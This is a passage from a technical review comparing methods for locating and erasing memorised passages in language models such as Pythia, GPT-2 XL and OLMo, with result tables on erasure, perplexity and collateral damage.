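On Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients is clearly better than Hard Concrete, erasing slightly more and doing little more than half the damage. On Pythia-6.9B the two are very close. Interpolating linearly between Hard Concrete's two results puts its damage at about 5.0 points when it erases 32.3, compared with 4.9 for integrated gradients. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Hard Concrete's damage seems to grow faster as the list gets longer. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives Hard Concrete slightly less damage, 3.1 points compared with 3.4.

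So Hard Concrete does more damage than integrated gradients at 0.5% on Pythia-6.9B, 14.7 points against 4.9, mostly because it erases much more. It needs only a fifth as many neurons for a similar result, and in the matched comparison on Pythia-6.9B it also raises perplexity less, by 0.16 instead of 0.37. Hard Concrete is better at finding a short list of influential neurons, but on this evidence those neurons are no more specific to the passage than the longer list from integrated gradients.

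Some methods can be compared directly because they erased similar amounts with lists of the same length. On Pythia-2.8B at 0.1%, Slimming lowers target accuracy by 17.4 points and integrated gradients by 16.7, but Slimming does nearly four times as much damage to other passages. At 0.5% on the same model, Zero-Out and Activations both lower target accuracy by about 26 points, but Activations does more than twice as much damage to other passages. The Activations result fits the earlier evidence that ranking by activity favours neurons that are active on nearly all text.

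Only the mask methods lowered target accuracy by more than 50 points. Integrated gradients might also do so with a longer list of neurons, but the damage it causes could then start to rise faster. Two list lengths are too few to show which method is better for thorough removal.

### Which other passages the model forgets

For GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues sorted the passages by type and recorded how each deletion affected every other passage. Deletions often reduced the model's accuracy on related text. When they removed the neurons that Hard Concrete had chosen for one mailing address, the model also lost much of its accuracy on other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare, the Bible and other well-known quotations. One small set of neurons mattered for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other methods produced similar patterns.

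One explanation is that the methods locate memorised text poorly. None of them penalises a neuron for supporting other passages, so a neuron that helps produce the format of any American address can rank highly for each address. Neurons specific to one address might exist but rank lower.

The other explanation is that the model uses the same neurons for several related passages. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous lines from different poems and books. If GPT-2 saw many such pages in training, it may have learned the quotations together. In that case, no method that selects whole neurons could remove one quotation without damaging the others.

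Similar patterns across methods are weak evidence for shared neurons, because the methods all score neurons on the target passage alone and could easily be wrong in the same way. Boglioni and colleagues nevertheless cite the deletion results as showing that the located neurons are largely shared across memorised sequences, although Chang and colleagues themselves leave the question open.

Two other papers make it plausible that at least part of the damage comes from the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations, which share less structure between what the model should forget and what it should keep, gave better trade-offs with all three algorithms. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that removing memorised sequences harmed a model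 more when they resembled the rest of its training text than when they were canaries, sequences planted for the experiment. Neither result concerns how the five methods choose individual neurons, so poor localisation could still account for some of the confusion.

One could test the first explanation by training a mask to erase one address while preserving the others, much as Bayazit and colleagues did for sets of facts. If that worked, it would show that the five methods had missed a more specific set of neurons. If it failed, the addresses might share neurons, or the search might not have been good enough.

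Damage to related text isn't always a fault. Someone deleting a private address would want to keep the address of a public building, but someone deleting a copyrighted poem might be happy to lose other poems by the same author. Chang and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether damage to related passages should count against a method.

### Running times

The table gives Chang and colleagues' timings for one sequence on Pythia-6.9B. The last column shows how long the 500 sequences in the test would take at the same rate.

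| Method | One sequence | 500 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 8.3 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 177 days |

As in the injection test, Zero-Out was too slow to run on Pythia-6.9B. The two slowest methods took this long even though the researchers processed many modified activations in each batch and kept the graphics card almost fully busy.

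The times for the mask methods exclude the search for good settings, which could add a lot for anyone removing only a few passages. With hundreds of passages, Hard Concrete's speed is a strong reason to choose it over integrated gradients, at least on Pythia-6.9B, where the two do similar damage for similar erasure. Activations is much faster still, but on both Pythia models Hard Concrete at 0.1% erases more than Activations does at 0.5% and does about half the damage.

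### Agreement with the injection test

Chang and colleagues report the same ranking of methods in both tests, from Hard Concrete down to Activations, and take this as a sign that the tests reflect the same underlying ability. The ranking holds only partly for both planted sentences and naturally memorised text.

The results of the two tests agree most clearly on the mask methods, which erase the most from the target in the deletion test for all three models and both list lengths, and take the top two places throughout the injection test. In both tests, Zero-Out generally does better than integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL, while integrated gradients does better on Pythia-2.8B.

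Activations does well in the injection test but poorly in the deletion test. With planted sentences and 0.1% injection, it beat integrated gradients in every comparison on the Pythia models. In the deletion test, it has the lowest erasure in every comparison when measured by accuracy. This may be because a method can score in the injection test by finding neurons that hardly affect the prediction, whereas its deletion score depends only on the neurons' effect. The deletion test doesn't include the smallest GPT-2 model, on which Activations was clearly last at finding planted neurons.

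Whether Activations ranks last also depends on the measure. On Pythia-2.8B at 0.5%, deleting the neurons it selects raises the edit distance on the target by 52.2 characters, compared with 45.2 for Zero-Out and 52.5 for integrated gradients. It also beats Zero-Out on this measure at 0.1%.

The claimed agreement also concerns only the target passage. Integrated gradients spares other memorised text best in every setting, while Hard Concrete spares it least on Pythia-6.9B at 0.5%. The injection test has no corresponding measure, so it cannot support or contradict this ranking.

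Chang and colleagues also ran significance tests on the deletion results, comparing each mask method with integrated gradients on target accuracy. At a threshold of 0.05 divided by six, Hard Concrete did significantly better in all six tests and Slimming in five. Most of the p-values are tiny, so chance variation between passages probably doesn't explain why the mask methods erased more. But the tests use lists of equal length and don't measure damage to other text. They also don't compare Hard Concrete with Slimming, or Activations with any other method, so they can't confirm the full ranking.

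Slimming failed only one test, on Pythia-2.8B at 0.1%, with a p-value of 0.12. As noted above, Slimming and integrated gradients erased almost the same amount in that case, but Slimming did nearly four times as much damage.

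## The same methods on other models and other memorised data

In Chang and colleagues' deletion test, Hard Concrete generally erased the most and Activations the least. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran all five methods on small models they had trained themselves, and three on Pythia. Their results don't follow the same order, and on both Pythia models Activations did better than Hard Concrete. They were comparing 17 ways to stop a model from reciting its training data, so they tested the five methods as remedies and didn't directly test whether the methods find the right neurons.

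### Planted errors and planted triggers

The small models, called TinyMem, share GPT-2's design but have 418,000 to 9.6 million weights. Some learn number sequences in which a fixed rule, such as adding 2 or multiplying by 7, produces each number from the one before. Others learn Wikipedia text. The researchers planted two kinds of material in the training data.

*Noise* changes some entries of a training sequence by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14. The model has memorised the altered sequence if, given the first 50 tokens of the clean sequence, it produces the next 50 tokens of the altered one, including the errors. A model that had learned only the rule would continue without the errors, so this test avoids the false positives that predictable suffixes cause.

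A *backdoor* is a trigger after which one token repeats until the end of the sequence. For the number models, the researchers tested the backdoor on triggered sequences held out of the training data. A model that passes this test has learned a rule it can apply to new sequences, rather than memorising a passage.

The table shows results for four-layer models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of planted sequences that the model still reproduces. The second is the model's accuracy on clean number sequences, or its perplexity on clean Wikipedia text.

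| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Slimming | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Zero-Out | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0 / 95.5 | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 |
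| Activations | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |

The methods don't rank in the same order in all four columns. Every method removes the Wikipedia noise completely, but Zero-Out does the least harm to other text and Hard Concrete the most. Zero-Out has almost no effect on the number backdoor, while Activations and integrated gradients remove the behaviour completely with little harm to other text. Zero-Out would fail in this way if several neurons could each trigger the repetition, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

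All five methods leave the Wikipedia backdoor fully intact and perplexity almost unchanged, so the edits behind these results had almost no effect. This comes from how Sakarvadia and colleagues chose which result to report. They ran each method with several settings, including lists of up to 10% of the neurons, and picked the run with the lowest score. For language models, the score is the percentage change in memorisation plus the percentage change in perplexity, with a penalty of 100 if memorisation didn't fall.

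An edit that does nothing therefore scores 100. An edit that removes the backdoor completely scores −100 plus the percentage rise in perplexity, so it beats doing nothing unless perplexity at least triples. If the researchers applied the rule as printed, no run within their time limit removed the backdoor completely without at least tripling perplexity. Five of the six methods that removed individual weights also left at least 93% of the backdoored sequences in place, so the difficulty wasn't limited to neurons.

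### A different order on Pythia

For Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the 505 passages that Chang and colleagues had collected for each model, but applied a stricter test. Given the 32-token prefix, the model had to produce the next 40 tokens exactly under greedy decoding. Pythia-6.9B passed on 89.3% of its passages and Pythia-2.8B on 53.5%. The researchers left out integrated gradients and Zero-Out because both methods require so much computation. For comparison, the table also includes Subnet and BalancedSubnet, which mask individual weights.

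| Method | 2.8B: memorised (%) | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: memorised (%) | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.5 | 22.0 | 89.3 | 19.5 |
| Activations | 8.9 | 27.9 | 7.1 | 25.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 31.9 | 23.2 | 58.0 | 20.1 |
| Subnet | 9.9 | 30.1 | 3.2 | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 22.7 |

On Pythia-6.9B, Activations leaves about half as many memorised passages intact as Hard Concrete and does less damage to ordinary text. On Pythia-2.8B, the two erase almost the same amount, but Activations again does less damage.

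Slimming is harder to rank, because it erases much less but also harms ordinary text much less. The selection rule, which was similar for Pythia, allows a partial comparison. Slimming's chosen run on Pythia-6.9B cut memorisation by 35% and raised perplexity by 3.5%, for a score of about −31. Activations cut memorisation by 92% and raised perplexity by 31%. If any Slimming run had matched the 92% cut while raising perplexity by less than about 60%, it would have scored better than the chosen run and replaced it in the table. So among the settings tried, Activations was better for thorough removal, again assuming that the researchers followed their rule. The results don't show which method is better for light removal.

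The perplexities aren't directly comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, who measured 5.24 for the intact Pythia-6.9B. Relative changes are safer to compare, and by that measure these edits disrupted the model much more. Hard Concrete raised perplexity by 39% here, compared with 10% when Chang and colleagues removed 0.5% of the neurons.

### One list for hundreds of passages

Chang and colleagues made a separate list of neurons for each passage and restored the model before testing the next one. Sakarvadia and colleagues don't say outright whether they did this too, but they seem to have made one list for the whole set. Their algorithms for individual weights take the full set of memorised sequences as input. Hard Concrete took 58 seconds on Pythia-6.9B, about as long as Chang and colleagues needed for a single passage. At that speed, separate lists for 505 passages would have taken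 more than eight hours.

They report that most of the neuron methods removed about 4–6% of a model's neurons, which in Pythia-6.9B would be between 21,000 and 31,000. That averages roughly 40 to 60 neurons for each of the 505 passages, whereas Chang and colleagues removed about 2,500 for one passage at their larger setting.

A joint list could favour Activations, because the goal is to erase all the memorised passages together and removing a neuron that supports many of them helps. In the original deletion test, choosing such a neuron counted against a method because removing it damaged text that should survive. In that test on Pythia-2.8B, Activations did more than twice as much damage to other memorised passages as Zero-Out for the same erasure, but much of that damage would count as success in the new test.

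A joint list is harder for the mask methods to find. If Slimming or Hard Concrete minimises the average loss over 505 passages, keeping a neuron that matters for only one passage lowers the average by 1/505 of the reduction in that passage's loss. The penalty for keeping the neuron stays the same, so the mask will tend to drop it and keep neurons that many passages share. Some of those will be necessary for modelling English in general, which might explain why removing the neurons selected by Hard Concrete did so much damage.

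The change of measure may matter just as much. Suppose a model has memorised 100 passages of 40 tokens. One edit causes a single error in every passage, and another makes 60 passages unrecognisable but leaves the other 40 perfect. Under an exact-match test, the first edit leaves 0% memorised and the second leaves 40%. Under teacher forcing, the first edit leaves 97.5% of tokens correct and the second not much more than 40%. The two measures rank the edits in opposite orders, and a method that does a little damage to everything will do well on the exact-match test.

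Tuning is another possible cause. The published search for the two mask methods covers list length and the number of passes through the data, but not the strength of the penalty, the learning rate or Hard Concrete's temperature. Chang and colleagues had found both methods sensitive to such settings and tuned them on single passages, and values that suit one passage may be wrong for 505. Activations has only one setting, the list length. The researchers also let each method use its own best list length, whereas Chang and colleagues compared lists of equal length.

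These differences occur together on Pythia, so we can't tell from the results which one produced the reversal. Results on the small models suggest that Activations doesn't always rank first with exact matching and a joint list. On the noisy number sequences, Hard Concrete leaves more of the planted material but keeps accuracy at 94.7%, against 87.4% for Activations, and a user could reasonably prefer either method. One could isolate the effect of the measure by counting exact greedy matches after Chang and colleagues' original deletions. One could isolate the effect of the joint list by making one list for all the passages and otherwise keeping their procedure.

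### BalancedSubnet, a mask over single weights

BalancedSubnet, the method that Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend, learns which individual weights to remove. A neuron in Pythia-6.9B has over 8,000 weights, half of them in its row of $W$ and half in its output vector. Removing the neuron disables them all, while BalancedSubnet can remove some and keep the rest.

Every weight gets a score, which starts at a random value. At each step, the program goes back to the original weights and switches off a fixed share of them in each layer, choosing those whose scores are largest in absolute value. It then runs the reduced model on a batch that mixes memorised passages with other text and computes

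$$L = w\,\ell_{\text{other}} - (1 - w)\,\ell_{\text{mem}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on the other text and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. Minimising $L$ makes the memorised text less likely and keeps the other text likely. The backward pass adjusts the scores, and the original weights never change. The program gets its gradients from the straight-through estimator. After up to 20 passes through the data, it sets the top-scoring weights to zero for good.

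The first term limits the damage to other text. Suppose $w = 0.7$ and removing a weight raises the memorisation loss by 1, which lowers $L$ by 0.3. If the removal also raises the loss on other text by 0.1, that adds 0.07 to $L$, so $L$ still falls overall. If the loss on other text rises by more than about 0.43, $L$ increases and the mask should keep the weight.

BalancedSubnet searches directly for weights whose removal stops the recitation, as Bayazit and colleagues' masks did for facts, whereas Slimming and Hard Concrete search for a sufficient set. BalancedSubnet's training objective therefore matches what the test measures.

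On Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet leaves 6.5% of the passages memorised, and the model's perplexity is 22.7 afterwards. The Activations method leaves about the same share but raises perplexity almost twice as much. Of the eleven methods that remove neurons or weights, only BalancedSubnet removed the Wikipedia backdoor. It did so completely and raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9.

### Smaller units or the protective term?

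BalancedSubnet's advantage might come from working with single weights, from the term that protects other text, or from both. The best evidence on the term is Subnet, which is the same method without it. (Sakarvadia and colleagues introduce Subnet as a search for the subnetwork responsible for memorised text, but according to their technical description it, too, trains the mask to raise the loss on that text.)

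On Pythia-2.8B, the two methods leave almost the same share of passages memorised, 9.9% and 9.1%, but Subnet raises perplexity by 8.1 and BalancedSubnet by 1.0. On the number backdoor, where Subnet cut accuracy to 62%, BalancedSubnet removes the behaviour completely and keeps accuracy at 97%. The protective term clearly makes a large difference, but some of the gap could come from tuning. BalancedSubnet has an extra setting, $w$, and the researchers searched 72 combinations of settings for it on each Pythia model, compared with 24 for Subnet and 5 for Activations. They don't mention using separate passages to choose the settings.

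Smaller units don't seem to help much without that term. Subnet and Activations both lack it, and on Pythia-2.8B Activations leaves slightly fewer memorised passages than Subnet, at a lower perplexity. On Pythia-6.9B, Subnet erases more but also damages the model more. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude from all their Pythia results that weight-based methods remove memorisation better than neuron-based ones. But on Pythia-6.9B, every weight-based method except BalancedSubnet also did more damage, leaving the model with a higher perplexity than any of the three neuron-based methods did.

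The term isn't enough by itself either, since another weight method, Greedy, also takes other text into account but raised Pythia-6.9B's perplexity from 19.5 to 34.6. Greedy removes weights one by one, ranked by the absolute value of their gradient in a combined objective. This ignores the gradient's sign, so a weight can rank highly because the model needs it for ordinary text. Greedy was also so slow that the researchers tried only one setting on Pythia.

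None of the 17 methods is a neuron mask with the same protective term, so we can't tell how much masking individual weights instead of whole neurons helps. Bayazit and colleagues protected other text with both kinds of mask, and their neuron masks still damaged other facts more than their weight masks did. Masking individual weights may therefore help mainly when the objective includes a term that protects other text.

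BalancedSubnet's success is also weak evidence of where a passage is stored. In Pythia, Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2–10% of the weights, while most of the other weight methods removed less than 0.01%. Even 2% of Pythia-6.9B is well over 100 million weights. Many of the removed weights may have mattered to neither kind of text, because the mask must remove a set number of weights and there is no penalty for removing ones that don't matter.

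### Erasing passages that nobody listed

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text it should erase. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compares it with its own method, which tries to remove recitation in general. That method uses *curvature*, a measure of how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. A single memorised passage depends on sharply curved directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many texts use stay curved.

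The method splits a weight matrix into components, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. It estimates each component's average curvature by multiplying how strongly its input pattern occurs in ordinary text by how sensitive the loss is to its output pattern. It then keeps the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removes the rest. The researchers edited three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 this way.

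They tested both methods on memorised passages from the pretraining data, the kind of text BalancedSubnet was trained on, and on memorised historical quotations, which were not part of its training. The table also includes a simpler edit that uses no text. It splits a matrix into components by size, using singular value decomposition, and drops the smallest ones.

| Method | 7B: passages (%) | 7B: quotations (%) | 7B: perplexity | 1B: passages (%) | 1B: quotations (%) | 1B: perplexity |
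|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.4 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.9 |

The methods perform similarly on passages from the pretraining data, but the curvature edit removes far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet does. Merullo and colleagues also report that it keeps perplexity lower, but this is true only of the larger of the two models. The simpler edit does almost as well on that model, so measuring curvature seems to add little there.

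Whether BalancedSubnet's result on the quotations is a failure depends on the purpose. The curvature edit would better suit someone who wants a model to stop reciting altogether. Someone removing one private address would want everything else to survive, but BalancedSubnet also lost about 40% of the quotations.

Both edits have side effects that perplexity doesn't show. After the curvature edit, the larger model kept only 66–74% of its original performance on arithmetic-heavy tests and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, but it kept nearly all its ability in logical reasoning. BalancedSubnet made the model produce mostly nonsense when given memorised text. This may be because its memorisation loss has no upper limit, so optimising the mask can keep making the true tokens less likely even after the model has stopped reciting them.

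### Passages that only look memorised

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, show that teacher forcing can badly overestimate recitation. They screened 10 million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data. For each sentence, they found the 20-token stretch where the model's teacher-forced predictions best matched the true text, and kept it if the match had a BLEU score above 0.5. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and depends on shared runs of one to four tokens. This gave 6,831 candidates.

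They then gave the model only the text before each stretch and let it write 20 tokens by itself. Of the candidates, 634 (9.3%) reached a BLEU of 0.75, and 336 matched the original exactly. Part of the drop is due to the second threshold being stricter. But the median candidate scored only 0.148 and got two tokens right before its first mistake, so most weren't close to either threshold. In three other models, between 4% and 6% of candidates passed.

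We should expect a large drop when every token must be right. If a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time given the true preceding text, and its errors are independent, it will get 20 in a row right only about 12% of the time.

This problem affects the measurements Chang and colleagues made after deletion, because accuracy under teacher forcing can miss many failed recitations, both of the target and of the other passages. It doesn't cast doubt on whether the model had memorised the passages, since they had passed a greedy test before any deletion.

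Greedy decoding has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a passage that is still easy to obtain with other decoding methods. Hakimi and colleagues therefore generated another 20 continuations for each passage, using random sampling and *beam search*, which tracks several likely continuations at once. After one of their edits, the model reproduced 14.5% of the passages with greedy decoding and 24.5% across all 21 attempts. The Pythia and OLMo-2 results above rely on greedy decoding alone, so they may overstate how complete the removal was.

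### Changing what a neuron writes

Hakimi and colleagues' main proposal is to edit neurons instead of switching them off. One neuron can serve several purposes, and setting its activation to zero removes its contribution to all of them. Their method leaves the activation alone and changes the output vector $v_i$, aiming to lower the score of one token in the passage and disturb the others as little as possible. The change $\Delta$ is the vector that minimises

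$$\sum_w \left(e_w \cdot \Delta - \delta_w\right)^2$$

where $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$, $\delta_w$ is the requested change for the token being suppressed, and $\delta_w$ is zero for every other token. OLMo-7B has over 50,000 token vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so no $\Delta$ can meet all these requests. The edit achieves only a fraction $c$ of the requested change, and $c$ depends on the token.

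To compensate, the method makes a large change. A neuron that adds 1 to the token's score before the edit adds $1 - 21c$ afterwards, so with $c = 0.2$ it subtracts 3.2. The edit is both more selective and stronger than zero ablation, which would only reduce the neuron's contribution to 0.

The researchers choose neurons with their own procedure rather than any of the five methods. They pick one token in the passage and up to five layers whose feed-forward output favours it. In each layer, they take the five neurons whose contributions lie closest to the running state after the block. They keep a neuron only if the token is among the 50 that its output vector raises most or the 50 it lowers most. A second version repeats this at several tokens, choosing at each stage the token with the most expected suppression for the size of the edit. Its main setting allows at most five changes.

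The baseline sets the output vectors of the same neurons to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing their activations. The table gives results for the 634 passages. The last column shows how often the edit spoiled a correct prediction of the same tokens in other text.

| Edit | Average number of changes | Still reproduced, greedy (%) | Still reproduced, 21 attempts (%) | Same tokens spoiled elsewhere (%) |
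|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, one token | 2.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 1.7 |
| Rewrite, one token | 2.8 | 41.0 | 63.6 | 7.1 |
| Zero, several tokens | 5.0 | 49.8 | 71.9 | 4.7 |
| Rewrite, several tokens | 5.0 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 19.3 |

Rewriting suppresses the memorised passage far more than zeroing does, but it also spoils about four times as many predictions of the same tokens elsewhere, presumably because neurons that supported those tokens now suppress them. On randomly chosen text, rewriting changes the model's predictions less than zeroing does. This partly supports the argument about neurons with several purposes, but a fairer test would compare edits that suppress the passage equally well.

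The advantage of rewriting over zeroing also varies between models. On Llama2-7B, rewriting at one token left 62.7% of passages intact under greedy decoding, compared with 85.0% for zeroing. On OLMo-1B, zeroing did slightly better, leaving 88.3% intact compared with 92.2% for rewriting, though the selection procedure found neurons to change for only 57% of that model's passages.

The zeroing results shouldn't count against the five methods, because those methods would remove thousands of neurons and this baseline removes about three. Zeroing so few neurons had a surprisingly large effect. It stopped greedy reproduction for 31% of the passages in OLMo-7B, while rewriting an equal number of random neurons from the same layers stopped it for only 0.3%.

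Each of these edits starts from a fresh copy of the model. Hakimi and colleagues also applied the five-change version to 100 passages in succession without restoring the weights. Perplexity started at 16.6 and rose by an average of 1.3 after 50 passages and 52.9 after 100. The final increase ranged from 1.5 to 107.7, depending only on the order of the passages.

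## Whether a memorised sequence has neurons of its own

All five methods return a list of neurons for any passage, whether or not the model keeps that passage in a small group of neurons. They assume that such a group exists, that it lies in the feed-forward blocks and that it does little besides store the passage. If that premise is wrong, better scoring can't isolate such a group. The deletion test gave one reason to doubt the premise, because deleting the neurons also damaged related passages, and later studies give others.

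### One layer or many

Chang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL stores a passage mainly in one layer. They removed 0.1% of the neurons in each layer except the bottom one, about 301 in total, and compared this with removing 301 neurons from a single layer, which is 4.7% of that layer. They repeated the comparison for each layer.

When integrated gradients was used to select the neurons, removing neurons from one layer erased less of the target than removing them across 47 layers. The only exception was the bottom layer, where removal also badly affected the other passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that memorised information is distributed over many layers, and suggest that the bottom layers do general processing needed for all text.

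This is good evidence against storage in a single layer, but weaker evidence about how evenly a passage is spread. The distributed list takes only the six or so highest-scoring neurons from each layer, while the single-layer list extends to the 301st. In the four-neuron example, suppose A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. Removing both neurons from the first layer lowers the margin from 6 to 2, and removing both from the second lowers it from 6 to 1. Removing A and B, one from each layer, lowers it to −2. Distributed removal has the larger effect here because each layer has only one neuron that matters much. It would also have the larger effect if the two layers held backup copies of the same information, so the experiment can't show whether the layers hold copies or different parts of the passage.

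### Stories and random tokens

Neurons spread across many layers could still be specific to one passage. *Memorization Sinks* tests how separable such neurons are by comparing natural text with random text. The researchers trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 simple short stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories. They then ran Chang and colleagues' code for Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, removed varying numbers of neurons, and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated sequences and on unseen stories.

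Both methods raised the loss on the repeated sequences in both versions, so they found neurons that mattered to those sequences. Hard Concrete had little success removing either kind of sequence without harming the model. Integrated gradients did less harm and removed the random strings very effectively, but was much less successful with the plain stories. With both methods, removing plain stories damaged the model's predictions on unseen stories more than removing random strings did.

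The measure favours random strings because a model that has forgotten a story can still predict much of it from ordinary English, so the loss can rise only a little. For a random string, once forgotten, the loss can reach about 10.8 per token with a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. Some of the apparent success on random strings may come from this difference. The researchers also tuned Hard Concrete for the lowest loss on unseen text after removal, which may have ruled out settings that erased more.

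They explain the difference between the two kinds of text by *entanglement*, meaning that the model memorises natural text partly with features it also uses for other text. Their proof concerns a two-layer linear network, where gradient descent from suitable starting weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under the proof's assumptions, that solution doesn't store a passage entirely in features used only for that passage.

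A simplified example has two texts, a memorised passage and one other. Each has a feature of its own, and they share a third. Every feature has strength 1, so a text's score is the sum of the weights on its two features. Training must raise the passage's score by 2 and leave the other text's score unchanged.

| | Separate storage | Mixed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the passage's own feature | 2 | 1.33 |
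| Weight on the shared feature | 0 | 0.67 |
| Weight on the other text's own feature | 0 | −0.67 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 2.67 |

Training therefore tends towards the mixture. Deleting the passage's own feature then leaves a third of the memorised score. Deleting the shared feature as well removes the rest, but also lowers the other text's score by 0.67.

The theorem rules out only completely separate storage. It does not estimate how much mixing to expect in a transformer, which is nonlinear and can have more than two layers.

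### Reserving neurons during training

Since ordinary training mixes the two, the researchers tried to keep them apart from the start. In each layer they reserved some neurons for memorisation. They let repeated stories update only those neurons and all other stories update only the rest. They therefore knew the correct location in advance, much as in the injection test.

Removing the reserved neurons still harmed predictions on unseen stories, and the harm grew as training went on. The two groups of neurons had been active together on every text, so the general neurons had adjusted to the output of the reserved ones, which the researchers call *co-adaptation*. The model was also worse on unseen stories before any removal, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated text. So even if a method found exactly the right neurons, removing them could still harm predictions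 on other text.

Their second design, which gives the paper its name, leaves 70% of the feed-forward neurons active on all text. The other 30% form a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each training sequence has an identifier that selects 30% of the pool, and only those sinks are active whenever the sequence appears. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, that makes about 2,870 shared neurons and 1,230 sinks, of which about 370 are active on any one sequence. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

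The design relies on forgetting. Between appearances of a repeated story, updates from other text partly overwrite what the model learned about its exact wording. The sinks are off for most of those updates, so they keep more of the wording than the shared neurons do. In a run where one sequence repeated every 40 steps, the loss on that sequence varied less between repetitions than in ordinary training. Because each sink is usually off, the rest of the model also has less opportunity to depend on it.

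With the pool removed, the model predicted unseen stories about as well as one trained normally. Its loss on the repeated stories was roughly two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, whereas an ordinary model's loss on them is close to zero. This trade-off was better than that of Hard Concrete or integrated gradients. The design still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on web text and repeated stories, the design closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and unseen stories.

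Even so, no sequence has neurons of its own in this design. Each sink is active on about 30% of all sequences, so removing one story's sinks would also remove about 30% of any other story's. The researchers always removed the entire pool, so their results show that training can largely separate memorised wording from general ability, but not whether one story can be removed while the others stay.

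The idea came from *example-tied dropout*, which Maini, Mozer and colleagues described in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). Chang and colleagues summarise the method as reserving neurons for memorising mislabelled examples and then dropping those neurons. A wrong label on an image is probably easier to confine to its own neurons than a story is. What a classifier learns from other images gives it little help in producing the wrong label, so the label is less likely to share features with general knowledge. Repeated stories, however, teach a model something about stories in general. In *Memorization Sinks*, leaving them out of training worsened predictions on unseen stories, so the shared neurons had to learn from the repeated text without retaining its wording.

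### Neurons that serve several features

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. This can work because any one text contains only a few of the features, so the overlapping combinations seldom interfere. But a single neuron then helps represent several features, which may be unrelated. In their study of how components change during further training, Chen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that encodes both sports and geography.

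Suppose four neurons, K, L, M and N, store six passages, each in a different pair: KL, KM, KN, LM, LN and MN. Each neuron helps store three passages, so no passage has a neuron of its own, only a unique pair. A perfect method would identify K and L for the first passage. Removing both neurons would erase that passage, but four of the other five would also lose one of their two neurons.

No neuron-level score can avoid this damage, because K and L are the correct neurons to identify, but a smaller edit can reduce it. Each passage can be represented as a vector with 1 for each neuron it uses and 0 for the others. Deleting K and L removes half the squared length of the vector for passage KM. Deleting only the component along the vector for KL removes a quarter, and still erases the first passage completely. This is a reason to edit individual weights, or to rewrite output vectors as Hakimi and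 colleagues did, instead of switching off whole neurons.

Superposition allows passages to share many neurons but doesn't require it. In a layer of Pythia-6.9B, two random lists of 82 neurons would share fewer than one on average, so the 500 passages in the deletion test could have nearly separate lists. However, the same neurons must also represent everything else the model has learned, and producing a passage in natural English requires much of that.

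### What attention contributes

None of the five methods would find an attention head, even one that played a role in recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined all the components of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued perfectly for 50 tokens with 12,422 on which it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens. The gradients for memorised paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers, in both attention and feed-forward blocks.

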